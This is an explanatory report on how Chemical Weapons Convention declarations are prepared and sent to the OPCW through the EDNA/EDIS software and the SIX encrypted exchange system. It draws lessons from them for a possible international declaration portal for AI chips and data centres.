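# Electronic declarations at the OPCW: the EDNA software, the Secure Information Exchange system, and lessons for a compute declaration portal

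## What states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and binds 193 countries, its States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), receive declarations from governments and send inspectors to check them. Four countries remain outside the treaty, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for the United Nations. Israel has signed the treaty but not joined it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it.

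Each year about 100 governments send the OPCW's Secretariat reports on their chemical industry and trade. Since 2008 they have been able to prepare these reports in OPCW software, first EDNA and, from 2020, its successor EDIS. Since 2014 they have also been able to send them through an encrypted channel called SIX. Governments may one day want a comparable compute declaration portal, through which they would tell an international body what AI chips and data centres they hold. The OPCW's experience is a guide to how such a portal might work.

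States Parties must submit declarations under two articles of the Convention. Article III covers weapons, including stockpiles, old munitions and former weapons plants. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,304 tonnes, all of which had been destroyed by July 2023. Article VI covers the production, use and trade of chemicals for peaceful purposes. It accounted for 200 of the 229 inspections in 2024, according to the OPCW's annual report for that year (OPCW, 2025).

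Companies report to their country's National Authority, a government office that each State Party must set up to collect data from industry and deal with the OPCW. An Indian legislative text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, lists the duties of such an office, including checking declarations for accuracy and completeness, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information.

### Schedules and thresholds

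The declarations a country must make depend mostly on the chemical. The Convention sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve and blister agents. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine, can also go into weapons, but industry makes them in bulk.

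The Convention also covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals, because some of them could make weapons materials. An "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) is a site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in a year. A site also qualifies if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) on organic chemicals, acetone counts as an organic chemical for this purpose, but polymers do not. Ethanol counts if a plant synthesises it from ethene but not if it comes from fermentation. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt.

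Under Schedules 2 and 3, a government must declare any site that exceeds a lower quantity threshold, and the OPCW may also inspect any site that exceeds a higher one. Schedule 2 has three tiers of these thresholds, partly because part A of the list holds toxic chemicals and part B holds precursors, ingredients that could be used to make a weapon.

| Chemical | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
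|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk (the incapacitant BZ) | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The schedules also differ in which activities count towards these quantities. A Schedule 2 site is declarable if the amount it produced, the amount it processed (by diluting or purifying, for instance) or the amount it consumed by converting it into another chemical passes the threshold. For a Schedule 3 site, only production counts. The look-back period differs too, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) explains. A Schedule 2 site is declarable if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one, so a single year below the threshold does not end the duty to declare it.

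States declare less detail about more ordinary chemicals, according to *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), a paper for a training seminar in Beijing. For a Schedule 1 facility, the government must give the precise location and a detailed technical description. For a Schedule 2 site, it reports production capacity, the quantity of each chemical and where the chemical went. For a Schedule 3 site, it needs to report only the name, location and main activities. For an OCPF, it reports those details and a broad range for total output.

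### One plant's declaration, from factory to The Hague

Suppose a British plant consumed 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2025. Thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical and a precursor of mustard gas, is on Schedule 2B. Twelve tonnes exceeds both the 1-tonne threshold for declaration and the 10-tonne threshold for inspection.

The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) on Schedule 2 chemicals describe how a company makes its declaration. The UK National Authority first sends the company a legal notice with a deadline for replying. The company commits an offence if it misses the deadline without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives false information. To reply, it logs in to a national online database and opens a form that already holds most of the site's details. It confirms that it exceeded the inspection threshold and gives the capacity of any plant that produces the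 chemical. It then enters the amounts the site produced, processed, consumed, bought and sold, with imports and exports broken down by country. It also names its British suppliers and customers, which helps the National Authority find other firms that should be declaring. Someone with legal authority to sign for the company then approves the form.

The National Authority combines this form with those from other organisations. It deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, nine filed for Schedule 2 sites, 66 filed for organic chemicals, and 253 supplied smaller figures that went into national totals. Britain sent its declaration for 2024 to The Hague through SIX on 18 March 2025, thirteen days before the deadline. Once the Secretariat has the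 figures, the thiodiglycol plant becomes one of the Schedule 2 sites open to inspection. There were 229 such sites at the end of 2024, and inspectors visited 42 that year.

Whether the plant in this example must be declared, and whether it can be inspected, also depends on the chemical's concentration, a figure the company supplies. If the 12 tonnes were a 65 per cent solution, the company would declare only the chemical in it, which is 7.80 tonnes. (The OPCW's handbook gives the same calculation for another Schedule 2B chemical; the final zero is there because governments report quantities to three figures.) The plant would still appear in the declaration, but it would fall below the inspection threshold unless it had used more in earlier years. If the concentration never rose above 30 per cent, an exemption for weak mixtures would apply and the company would have nothing to declare for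 the plant.

### Types of declaration and due dates

The thiodiglycol plant's 12 tonnes belong in an annual declaration on past activities (ADPA). Governments also report some activities before they happen. They use an annual declaration on anticipated activities (ADAA) for Schedule 2 and 3 sites and a separate forecast for Schedule 1 facilities. The dates below come from the handbook and from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

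| Declaration | Coverage | Due | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPA | Past year's activity at scheduled-chemical sites, national totals, updated list of OCPFs | Within 90 days of the end of the year | 31 March 2026, for 2025 |
| Schedule 1 forecast | Planned activity and production at Schedule 1 facilities | 90 days before the year begins | 2 October 2025, for 2026 |
| ADAA | Planned activity at Schedule 2 and 3 sites | 60 days before the year begins | 1 November 2025, for 2026 |
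| Additional activity | Schedule 2 or 3 plans that arise after the ADAA | 5 days before the activity starts | Varies |
| Initial declaration | All relevant chemicals and sites | 30 days after the Convention takes effect for the country | Varies |

Governments have further duties for Schedule 1 chemicals. Both the sending and the receiving government must notify the Secretariat 30 days before any transfer between them, and a government must declare a new Schedule 1 facility 180 days before the facility starts operating. By contrast, governments do not have to submit any forecast for OCPFs.

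The workload is very uneven as a result. By the end of March 2026, 101 governments had filed an ADPA for 2024, including 11 nil declarations, which state that there was nothing to declare. Only 41 had filed an ADAA for 2026, and only 24 had filed a Schedule 1 forecast. The many States Parties that filed nothing are not necessarily in breach. Tanzman and Kellman pointed out that a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical industry may never owe more than its initial declaration.

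Many countries with no declarable factory still have to declare because they trade in scheduled chemicals. Every ADPA from a country with enough Schedule 2 or 3 activity includes aggregate national data, which are the country's yearly totals for each such chemical, with imports and exports listed by partner country. These data do not identify companies or individual shipments. The trade thresholds apply to the country's total, and trade with one partner that falls below the threshold is reported only as less than that amount, so 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical appears as "<30 tonnes". The exporting and importing countries both report, so the Secretariat can compare their figures for the same trade. According to the declarations for 2023, 124 States Parties traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, and 59 traded about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals.

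### The number of facilities

At the end of 2024 the OPCW had 5,502 declarable facilities on its books, in 80 countries.

| Type | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

OCPFs make up 84 per cent of the total, so most entries describe fairly ordinary chemical plants in very little detail. Inspectors visited about 4 per cent of the sites open to them that year. For the rest, the Secretariat relied on the declarations and on what it knew from earlier visits.

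This makes the quality of the declarations very important. Tanzman and Kellman argued that if many governments file late or inaccurately, signs of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise" of harmless mistakes. They also expected good declarations to make inspections less intrusive, since inspectors who find no inconsistencies have less reason to ask for access to other parts of a site. Both points are inferences from the treaty's design, not findings, but they are plausible and are the main case for spending money on better declaration tools.

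Better forms and software do little to stop a government from lying in its declaration. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and later amended its Article III declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six warfare agents that it had left out. The Secretariat was never able to confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete.

### Confidentiality and the paper route

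Declarations can reveal what a company makes, how much it could make and whom it supplies. The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* therefore requires a classification system with uniform criteria. The system has three levels, and under the OPCW's rules the choice between them depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else.

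- **Restricted** applies where disclosure would harm the interests of a government, a company or the Convention itself.
- **Protected** applies where disclosure may cause substantial damage to them.
- **Highly Protected** applies where disclosure would cause serious damage, for example to national security or commercial secrecy.

The UK government tells companies to pick the lowest confidentiality level that fits, and to go above Restricted only for something like a process awaiting a patent. Even data that a company marks "not restricted" stays private until the company agrees to its release. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to treat its own name as highly protected, the top level, and the annual report still lists it as "a State Party".

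The classification also determines how a document may be sent. Governments can post or email unclassified papers to the Secretariat. According to the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014), they had to deliver classified ones in person until SIX opened in July 2014. The National Authority usually sent the declaration by diplomatic pouch, the sealed bag that governments use for mail to their embassies, to the country's permanent representation to the OPCW. An authorised representative then carried it to the Secretariat.

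Declarations on CD-ROM were sent the same way as paper ones, so preparing the data electronically did not speed up delivery. Letters about errors and trade mismatches were also confidential and needed the same protection. The Secretariat occasionally received confidential material by ordinary post or plain email, apparently because some senders had lost patience, and this put the material's security at some risk. Governments that filed late often blamed the logistics of transmission. The pouch is still in use, and in May 2026 the OPCW (2026) described it as the traditional route for classified information and a possible cause of delay.

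The handbook still contains most of the rules for paper declarations. Pages must be single-sided with a two-centimetre margin, and they may be ring-bound but not book-bound. The ink and paper must suit an ordinary black-and-white scanner, and red paper is forbidden "under any circumstances". To correct a figure, the National Authority sends a whole replacement page. If the replacement for page 45 takes up two pages, they are numbered 45/a and 45/b. If a government sends both a paper copy and an electronic file, the paper copy prevails.

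## Design documents: the EDNA and EDIS declaration software

The first detailed plan for replacing paper declarations came from a workshop in The Hague on 18 and 19 September 2000. Thirty-five people from 19 States Parties attended, including data specialists and officials who would use the resulting tools. At the time, governments sent the Secretariat their declarations on paper, and some also sent an electronic copy. According to the OPCW's *Results of the Technical Workshop on the Development of Electronic Tools* (2000), electronic files would save work for governments and the Secretariat, reduce errors in processing and transferring data, and make declarations clearer because everyone would use the same names for the same things.

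Much of the work was retyping data. According to US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), an unclassified cable that WikiLeaks later published, declarations were due at the start of April, and staff needed until late May to enter and then assess the data from about 50 States Parties. Staff stored the results in 24 separate Microsoft Access databases. Each State Party may also ask to see what the others have declared. By the end of 2002, 35 had requested and received such data, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003).

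### The common format and the specification

The participants spent much of the workshop on the Common Transmission File Structure (CTFS), a standard layout for declaration data. Many governments had already built their own databases, which were unlikely to store the data in the same way. With a common layout, each government has to convert its data only once, and the Secretariat has to read only one kind of file. According to the workshop's report, the CTFS was a precondition for exchanging data.

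The participants then drafted a specification for a program that would write and read CTFS files. An official would type figures into simple screens, and the program would save them in the standard layout. It would also do the reverse, opening a CTFS file and printing it on the OPCW's ordinary forms. The main requirements were:

- checks that each file is complete and consistent;
- shared code lists, taken from the OPCW's handbooks, for chemicals and other standard entries;
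- all six official languages of the Convention, as far as existing translations allowed, with text that a government could adapt into another language;
- an easy way to copy a whole declaration and keep it for later use;
- no licence fee, freely distributed source code, and nothing more demanding than a computer running Windows 98.

The specification also called for a cyclic redundancy check, a short number the program calculates from the contents of the file. If the recipient repeats the calculation and gets a different number, the file has changed on the way. The check detects accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new number to match.

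The participants decided that the program would not replace national databases or convert data from every one of them. This protected what governments had already spent, and a country with its own good system only had to learn the file format. The specification also left out delivery, with "none" entered under "communications interfaces", so an official would still have to get the program's output file to The Hague on a disk.

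Every country on the participant list was European except the United States, Canada, Japan and Nicaragua. The United States sent six people. China and India sent nobody, although each had at least ten Schedule 3 sites open to inspection, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2001. The requirements therefore came mostly from richer governments, several of which already had databases. Countries filing their first declarations had the most to gain from a free program but had little part in designing it.

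### Why the first release took until 2008

Under the workshop's plan, the OPCW would recruit a developer, produce an English version, consult interested governments and distribute the finished program in 2001. The first release came in November 2008. The most likely causes of the delay are a shortage of money, security concerns, and the program's dependence on a larger project that was also late.

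Money was a problem from the start, and the workshop's report put off development until January 2001 "for financial reasons". That same month the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, told its Executive Council of a serious cash-flow problem and a projected deficit of 6 to 7 million euros, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. The OPCW carried out only 75 of the 132 industry inspections budgeted for 2001, and 85 of 132 in 2002. The same shortage probably held up the software, although this is an inference from the inspection cuts, which came to more than a third in each year.

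Security was a harder problem. In 2002 the United States sent a declaration on CD-ROM, but with sensitive content removed. In April 2003 the OPCW called an acceptable way of filing electronically "urgently needed", and its staff were still working out how to exchange classified data electronically.

That year, Secretariat staff told a visiting team of outside security auditors that an earlier audit had certified the OPCW's classified computer network for confidential data. US Embassy The Hague (2003) reported that the auditors disagreed. They believed the earlier team had certified only a document management system and that nobody had formally evaluated the network for this role.

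By March 2004 the Secretariat had decided to meet a recognised security standard, which required about 25 documents for the new database and 30 for the network. The contractor lost a month working out whether it could meet a standard introduced at the last minute. When the US Embassy complained about the slow pace, Secretariat officials replied that a two-month delay was worthwhile if governments needed the assurance before they would send data. The officials chose to follow the standard without seeking formal certification, which could have added up to two years and at least $500,000.

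The declaration program also had to wait for the Verification Information System (VIS), the Secretariat's own software for storing and analysing the data, because the workshop had planned to develop the two together. In March 2004 the VIS was due to be finished on 31 March 2005. Seven new servers had arrived more than two months late, and a programmer would not start until June. The VIS evidently missed its finishing date, since the Director-General presented the concept for developing it to the Executive Council only in January 2005, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2014). What happened between then and late 2008 is less clear.

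Writing the declaration program was probably a smaller job than building a database that governments would trust with their declarations. The participants had drafted the program's specification in two days, but the database took years.

### Versions of EDNA and EDIS

The OPCW named the program EDNA, the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities, and released it in stages.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
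|---|---|---|
| EDNA 1.0 | November 2008 | OCPFs and aggregate national data |
| EDNA 2.0 | End of 2009 | Schedule 2 and 3 sites; automatic national totals |
| EDNA 2.1 | June 2010 | Incremental update |
| EDNA 2.5 | September 2012 | Better reports and data analysis |
| EDNA 3.0 | January 2014 | Schedule 1 facilities |
| EDNA update | Planned for January 2015 | Corrections, new product codes, updated list of chemicals |
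| EDIS 1 | February 2020 | Shared use by several offices; riot control agents; management of SIX users |
| EDIS 2.0 | September 2021 | Old chemical weapons |
| EDIS 2.1 | December 2021 | General improvements; revised declaration forms |

The first version of EDNA covered declarations for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), which had the most entries and the least detail. Version 2.0 added the more demanding declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 sites, including forecasts. It also linked site declarations to national totals, so officials no longer had to add up the figures by hand. Existing users could upgrade automatically and keep their data.

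Support for Schedule 1 declarations was the last to be added to EDNA, and it came later than planned. In *Electronic Declaration Software for National Authorities* (2008), the OPCW promised it for the second half of 2009, together with Schedules 2 and 3, but by May 2009 it had dropped Schedule 1 from that release. Per Runn, who had managed the project at its launch, told users in a presentation, *Electronic Declarations tool for National Authorities* (2009), that adding it would depend on what National Authorities required. Only about two dozen countries have a Schedule 1 facility, so the choice made sense, but it left those countries filing most of their declarations electronically and the rest on paper. They asked for the module again in 2012, when the Secretariat showed them a prototype, and got it in January 2014. Eight of them used it that year, according to the OPCW's *Status Report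 on the Verification Information System* (2015).

Users had to wait even longer for a feature that let offices share the work. EDNA suited countries where one official held all the data, but in many countries several ministries, agencies or regional offices each hold part of it, and somebody has to merge the parts. The OPCW's *Report of the Third User-Group Forum for the Electronic Declaration Tool* (2012) describes the feature as a repeated request from users. The Secretariat had assessed its complexity and scheduled it after version 2.5 and the Schedule 1 module. The feature arrived in February 2020, more than seven years later.

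By then the OPCW had started again with a successor, the Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS). Development began in 2018, and the OPCW (2019) described EDIS as the next version of EDNA. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2021), the first release kept all of EDNA's features and added shared use, a way to manage a country's SIX users, and declarations of riot control agents, which are mainly tear gases. The second version, in September 2021, covered old chemical weapons, such as shells left over from the First World War.

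Both additions fall under Article III, so the software was no longer only for reporting on industry, its original purpose. For a National Authority that dealt only with factories and trade, the main benefit of EDIS was that several offices could work on one declaration.

### Preparing one declaration

A 2012 OPCW flyer lists EDNA's functions in enough detail to follow a declaration through the program. Suppose a country has 20 OCPFs and one Schedule 2 plant like the British one described earlier. Last year the plant consumed 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, all imported from Germany. A trading company with no factory imported another 5 tonnes from Germany and sold it to small users.

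1. **Import last year's file.** If the official has no earlier file, the National Authority can write to the Secretariat for a CD with a recent declaration on it. Importing this fills in the details of every plant site. The CD holds the data in XML, a widely used text format that labels each item of data. EDNA can convert files between XML and the older CTFS.
2. **Select the facilities.** EDNA keeps a list of the country's facilities, and the official picks those that need declaring this year. Suppose one of the OCPFs has closed. The official leaves it out and picks the other 19 and the thiodiglycol plant.
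3. **Enter the new figures.** The official enters the 12 tonnes consumed and the 12 tonnes imported from Germany. The program includes the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals*, so the official can use its standard entry for thiodiglycol. This matters because the same substance also goes by the name bis(2-hydroxyethyl) sulfide, and two countries trading in it might otherwise use different names.
4. **Clear the warnings.** EDNA warns the user about inconsistent data and about information that the Convention requires. If the official has named the chemical but forgotten the quantity, this is the stage to put it right.
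5. **Add up the national totals.** The program can total the figures from the country's Schedule 2 and 3 sites, which gives 12 tonnes of imports from Germany. The trader's 5 tonnes are not in any site's declaration, so the official has to add them separately. Runn's presentation described an option in version 2.0 for storing data from traders, customs and undeclared plants for this purpose. The correct total is 17 tonnes.
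6. **Check and export.** EDNA has a set of standard reports for reviewing the national totals. It then generates a folder of files, which in 2012, before SIX opened, the official copied to a CD and sent with a covering letter by the same route as paper.

The program was free, but users needed a licence code from the Secretariat to install it. A government with its own database could skip most of these steps and use EDNA only to check that its files followed the required format. This kept a promise made at the 2000 workshop that the tool would not replace national systems. Five States Parties still filed with their own software in 2022.

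For everyone else, EDNA had become more than the workshop intended. The specification ruled out building a database for National Authorities, but EDNA kept a list of facilities, stored past declarations and held data on traders, so it performed many of the functions of a database. That was probably its most useful quality for a country with little money and only a few plants.

EDNA did not cover the earlier step, in which companies give their figures to their government. British companies submit online forms, which reach the UK Government immediately. In a country without such a system, companies might send paper forms or spreadsheets, and an official would copy the figures into EDNA. The retyping that the 2000 workshop wanted to eliminate in The Hague, and the errors it causes, could therefore continue in national capitals.

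### Errors that the software can and cannot catch

The flyer describes EDNA's warnings only in general terms. The table below applies that description and the 2000 specification to mistakes that could occur in the example.

| Mistake | Can the software catch it? |
|---|---|
| The official leaves a required field blank | Yes |
| The official enters a chemical under a name that is not in the handbook | Yes, if the official has to choose from the code list |
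| The national total is smaller than the sum of the declared sites | Yes |
| The file suffers damage in copying | Yes, through the cyclic redundancy check |
| The official types 1.2 tonnes instead of 12 | Probably not |
| The company reports a false quantity or concentration | No |
| The official does not know about the trader | No |
| The official does not know about a plant | No |

The software catches mistakes that are visible in the file itself, such as a missing entry or two figures that contradict each other. It cannot catch a wrong but plausible figure, because it has nothing to compare it with. If a plant understates its use of thiodiglycol as 1.2 tonnes, the declaration passes every test of format and completeness, and the mistake could take the plant off the list of sites open to inspection. A program could flag the sharp fall from the previous year, but such falls also have ordinary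 causes, such as a lost customer.

The same applies if the company enters 1.2 tonnes on purpose. Someone who carefully falsifies a declaration has a reason to make the figures consistent, so they are less likely to trigger a warning than an honest official in a hurry.

Pre-filled forms save typing and keep names and addresses consistent from year to year, but they also carry old mistakes forward. If nobody ever entered a plant in the facility list, it will be missing again next year, and the form does not prompt the official to look for it.

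Omitted plants were a concern when the OPCW was designing the software. In 2003 the OPCW reported that it was still concerned that some countries had not identified all their declarable facilities. Better forms would not have helped, because these governments did not know which facilities they had missed. From mid-2001 the Secretariat instead collected public information about each country's chemical industry and passed it to the government concerned. As a result, nine more States Parties had declared relevant activities or facilities by the end of 2002, according to the OPCW's annual report for that year.

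Other mistakes are found only when someone compares the declaration with a second source. If the official in the example forgets the trader, the country reports 12 tonnes of imports from Germany while Germany reports 17 tonnes of exports, and the Secretariat can see the mismatch. Inspections also allow such a comparison. The OPCW reported that, because of errors in declarations, inspectors went to three OCPFs in 2024 that were not open to inspection.

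The flyer is reliable evidence of what the program could do in 2012, since anyone who installed it could check. It also lists benefits such as more complete declarations, fewer requests for clarification and faster processing in The Hague. These are reasonable expectations, but they come from the organisation that was promoting the software, and the flyer gives no figures for them. A warning improves a declaration only if the official reads it and has the right data to hand. Checking whether that happened would require records of use, deadlines and errors.

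### No new version in 2024

Declaration software needs regular updates even without new features, because the forms and code lists keep changing. The update planned for January 2015 brought in new product codes and a newer list of chemicals. EDIS 2.1 came out in December 2021 to match revised forms that took effect the following month, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2022).

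The OPCW had tentatively planned another release for 2024 but did not issue it, citing its own priorities and "insufficient demand among States Parties for new features".

The first reason is plausible. The same annual report cites organisational priorities as the reason for pausing another software project, a new data analysis platform that was about 60 per cent complete. Programmers were also busy rebuilding the part of the VIS that stores industry declarations.

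The OPCW's second reason, low demand, could mean either that EDIS already did what its users needed, after more than a decade of requests and improvements, or that few people used it enough to ask for more. In 2022, two years after EDIS came out, as many States Parties still filed with EDNA as with EDIS, and those who had not switched were unlikely to ask for additions to the new program.

The code lists have since changed. The 2024 edition of the *Handbook on Chemicals* covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals, including 84 that are new to Schedule 1, according to the National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, an Indian government web page. The OPCW also replaced the handbook's old database with an online tool. Unless EDIS can load a new list without a new software version, its users may have to look up recent additions elsewhere, which would bring back some of the inconsistent naming that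 the shared lists are meant to prevent.

EDIS 2.1 still appears to be the latest version. In 2026 the OPCW's website still listed EDIS as its declaration system. The news headlines on the site's *Electronic Declarations* page include the launch of EDIS but no later release. EDIS has to produce files that the rebuilt VIS can read, so the next substantial change may have to wait for the new VIS, which was about 40 per cent complete at the end of 2024 and due at the end of 2026.

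## Design documents: the Secure Information Exchange system

EDNA and EDIS produce a folder of files but do not deliver it. The Secure Information Exchange system (SIX) let governments make an encrypted upload over the internet instead of sending a CD by diplomatic pouch.

### Why the OPCW built SIX

The Secretariat mainly wanted declarations to arrive sooner. Late filers had complained about transmission in a questionnaire that the Secretariat asks them to fill in, according to the OPCW's launch note. Governments had some interest in blaming the diplomatic pouch, since a slow delivery is less embarrassing than a National Authority that did not collect its figures in time. But the project also gathered data on delays along the traditional route, which two Secretariat staff members, Gulay and Milenkovic (2014), mention in *The Secure Information Exchange (SIX) Project at the OPCW*.

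Confidential letters went through the embassy, as declarations did, so a question about a single figure required one trip and the answer required another. Security was another reason for the system, since some senders were already avoiding the diplomatic pouch.

The project began in 2012, with a team drawn from the Secretariat's declarations, legal and IT security staff. In 2013 the team completed a feasibility study and showed the idea to the Industry Cluster, the Executive Council's forum for industry matters. Several States Parties then piloted the system by setting up the software, exchanging encryption keys and sending test documents. According to *Report by Mr Aladdin Alhmedawi Facilitator of the Secure Information Exchange System* (2014), auditors checked the system's security before the OPCW announced it. SIX opened in July 2014, and by October some governments were using it to send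 declarations.

SIX took about two years, while EDNA had taken eight. SIX was probably easier because it moves files without having to read them. It accepts any type of file, so it did not depend on a common data format or on the Secretariat's database. A National Authority that still fills in paper forms can send scans of them. The Secretariat also used software from outside suppliers for parts of the system, and it aimed to keep the extra cost low by relying on existing equipment and procedures.

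### Keys and fingerprints

SIX uses public-key encryption. Each user has a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The user gives the public key to anyone who needs it and keeps the private key secret. Only the private key can open a file encrypted with the public key. To send a declaration, an official therefore needs only the Secretariat's public key, and the two sides never have to share a password.

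The keys also make digital signatures possible. The official's program calculates a signature from the file's contents and the official's private key, and the Secretariat checks it with the official's public key. If anyone has changed a single digit in the file, the check fails. Unlike the cyclic redundancy check in the 2000 specification, a signature detects tampering, because nobody can produce a valid signature for the altered file without the private key.

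Verification data needs both encryption, which keeps it private, and signatures, which show who sent it and that it is intact. Coram, Hymel and colleagues make this point about remote monitoring equipment for nuclear inspections in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*. An adversary who could alter messages or insert fake ones might undermine inspectors' ability to check a plant operator's declarations.

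Encryption and signatures both depend on each side having the right public key. Suppose an intruder sends the Secretariat a public key and claims that it belongs to a particular official. If the Secretariat believes this, it will use that key to encrypt confidential letters, which the intruder can then open, and it will accept the intruder's signature as the official's.

A key fingerprint, a short code calculated from a public key, helps to prevent this because people can compare it much more easily than the key itself. For example, Cert-IST's *Sensitive information exchange*, a page from a French computer security team, gives a fingerprint of 40 hexadecimal characters and a telephone number to call to check it. Such a code has about 10<sup>48</sup> possible values, so an intruder has no realistic chance of making another key with the same fingerprint.

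The comparison is useful only if the fingerprint arrives by a route that the intruder does not control. In 2014 governments had to send it through the diplomatic channel, so SIX initially depended for its security on the route it was meant to replace. Under the new terms in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), a government may email both the fingerprint and the public key. This is faster, but an intruder who controls an official's mailbox could send a false key with a matching fingerprint. The head of the National Authority must sign the form, though a scanned signature is fairly easy to copy. The terms make both sides responsible for checking that keys are authentic but do not specify a method. Confirming the fingerprint by telephone, using a number the Secretariat already had, would remove most of the risk.

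### Sending one declaration

The official's country in the earlier example has 19 OCPFs and one thiodiglycol plant to declare, and it has not used SIX before. EDIS has produced the folder of files. Under the 2025 terms, the process is as follows.

1. The official generates a pair of keys and fills in the registration form with a name, job title, telephone number, email address and key fingerprint. The head of the National Authority signs the form and returns it to the Secretariat with the public key.
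2. The official downloads the Secretariat's public key from Catalyst, the OPCW's online platform for governments, and checks it.
3. The official logs in to the SIX portal. This takes a password and a second factor, a code from a software token. The registration form offers delivery of the token by email or to an iPhone or Android phone. At the first login the official also accepts the terms of use.
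4. The official signs the files with the official's own private key and encrypts them with the Secretariat's public key. The covering letter can be a scan of a signed original.
5. The official uploads the encrypted files. A notice on the screen confirms the upload, and the official can ask for a copy by email. The Secretariat is responsible for protecting the files from this point.
6. The system emails the Secretariat that the files are ready. Staff download them, and the system emails the official to confirm the download.
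7. Staff decrypt the files and write to the official to confirm that this worked. They copy the message to the Permanent Representative, the country's ambassador to the OPCW.

The first three notices are automatic: one for the upload, one telling the recipient that the files are available and one for the download. Staff send the fourth by hand to confirm that they can open the files. The first three would not reveal that an official had used an out-of-date key, because the upload and download could both succeed even though the Secretariat could not open the files. The 2014 terms described the fourth notice as confirming successful "processing". The 2025 terms use "decryption", which is more exact because the notice does not mean that staff have checked the figures in the declaration.

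Copying in the ambassador also keeps the embassy informed, because the National Authority can file through SIX without the embassy's involvement. Under the old system, the embassy handed over the declaration and so knew that it had arrived.

### How the terms changed in 2025

The OPCW rewrote the terms of use in May 2025 after online discussions with governments. The new terms make SIX easier to join and allow the Secretariat to send more through it, but they are less favorable to a government whose transmission fails.

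| | 2014 terms | 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised users | Two per State Party | Four per State Party |
| Registration form and public key | Through the diplomatic channel | Email is enough |
| What the Secretariat may send | Up to the classification the government chose | Anything up to Highly Protected |
| When a declaration counts as received | On upload, if the Secretariat can download it | On "first successful transmission" |
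| If a fault in SIX stops a transmission | The government is not in breach of its deadline | No rule |
| Signed paper copy | Not needed, unless national rules require it | Not needed, unless there is an operational requirement |

A limit of two users was awkward for a small office. If one was ill and the other had changed jobs, the country could not use SIX until it had registered somebody else. Four users give more cover and suit countries where several ministries deal with the OPCW, but each extra user adds a private key that somebody could lose or steal.

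A government that signs the 2025 form agrees to receive documents at every classification level. The 2014 form let it set a limit, such as unclassified documents only or nothing above Restricted. If it left that part blank, the Secretariat sent only unclassified material until the government clarified what it wanted. Existing users did not have to sign the new form, but their earlier limits appear to have lapsed because the terms treat continued use as acceptance. As in 2014, governments can send documents at any level and decide how to classify them.

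The rule on dates matters most close to a deadline. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2016), half of that year's SIX declarations on past activities arrived in the last two days before the deadline. If the official uploaded a declaration at 11 p.m. on 31 March, the last day for filing, and the Secretariat downloaded it the next morning, it would have been on time under the 2014 terms, because the date of upload counted as long as the download later succeeded. The 2025 terms do not define "successful transmission", which could mean the upload or the download. It probably means the upload, since the Secretariat becomes responsible for the files at that moment, but the old wording was clearer.

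Under the 2014 terms, a transmission counted as failed if the sender received no notice of a successful download. If the fault lay within SIX, the government was not in breach of its duty to file on time. This protection did not cover faults in the government's own computers or internet connection. A matching clause protected the Secretariat when it was the sender.

The 2025 terms contain neither clause, and they add that the OPCW is not liable "under any circumstances" for loss, damage or injury from the use of SIX. A government no longer has a written assurance that a fault in SIX will excuse it, so on paper it bears more of the risk. The added paragraph does not make the government responsible for a failed transmission, because it concerns compensation for losses, not compliance with treaty deadlines.

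In practice the change may matter little, because a government that files late has to explain why in a questionnaire, and a genuine fault in SIX would be a good explanation. An official filing near the deadline should still ask for the emailed copy of the upload notice as evidence. SIX logs every action, but the 2025 terms mention only the Secretariat's use of the logs in a dispute.

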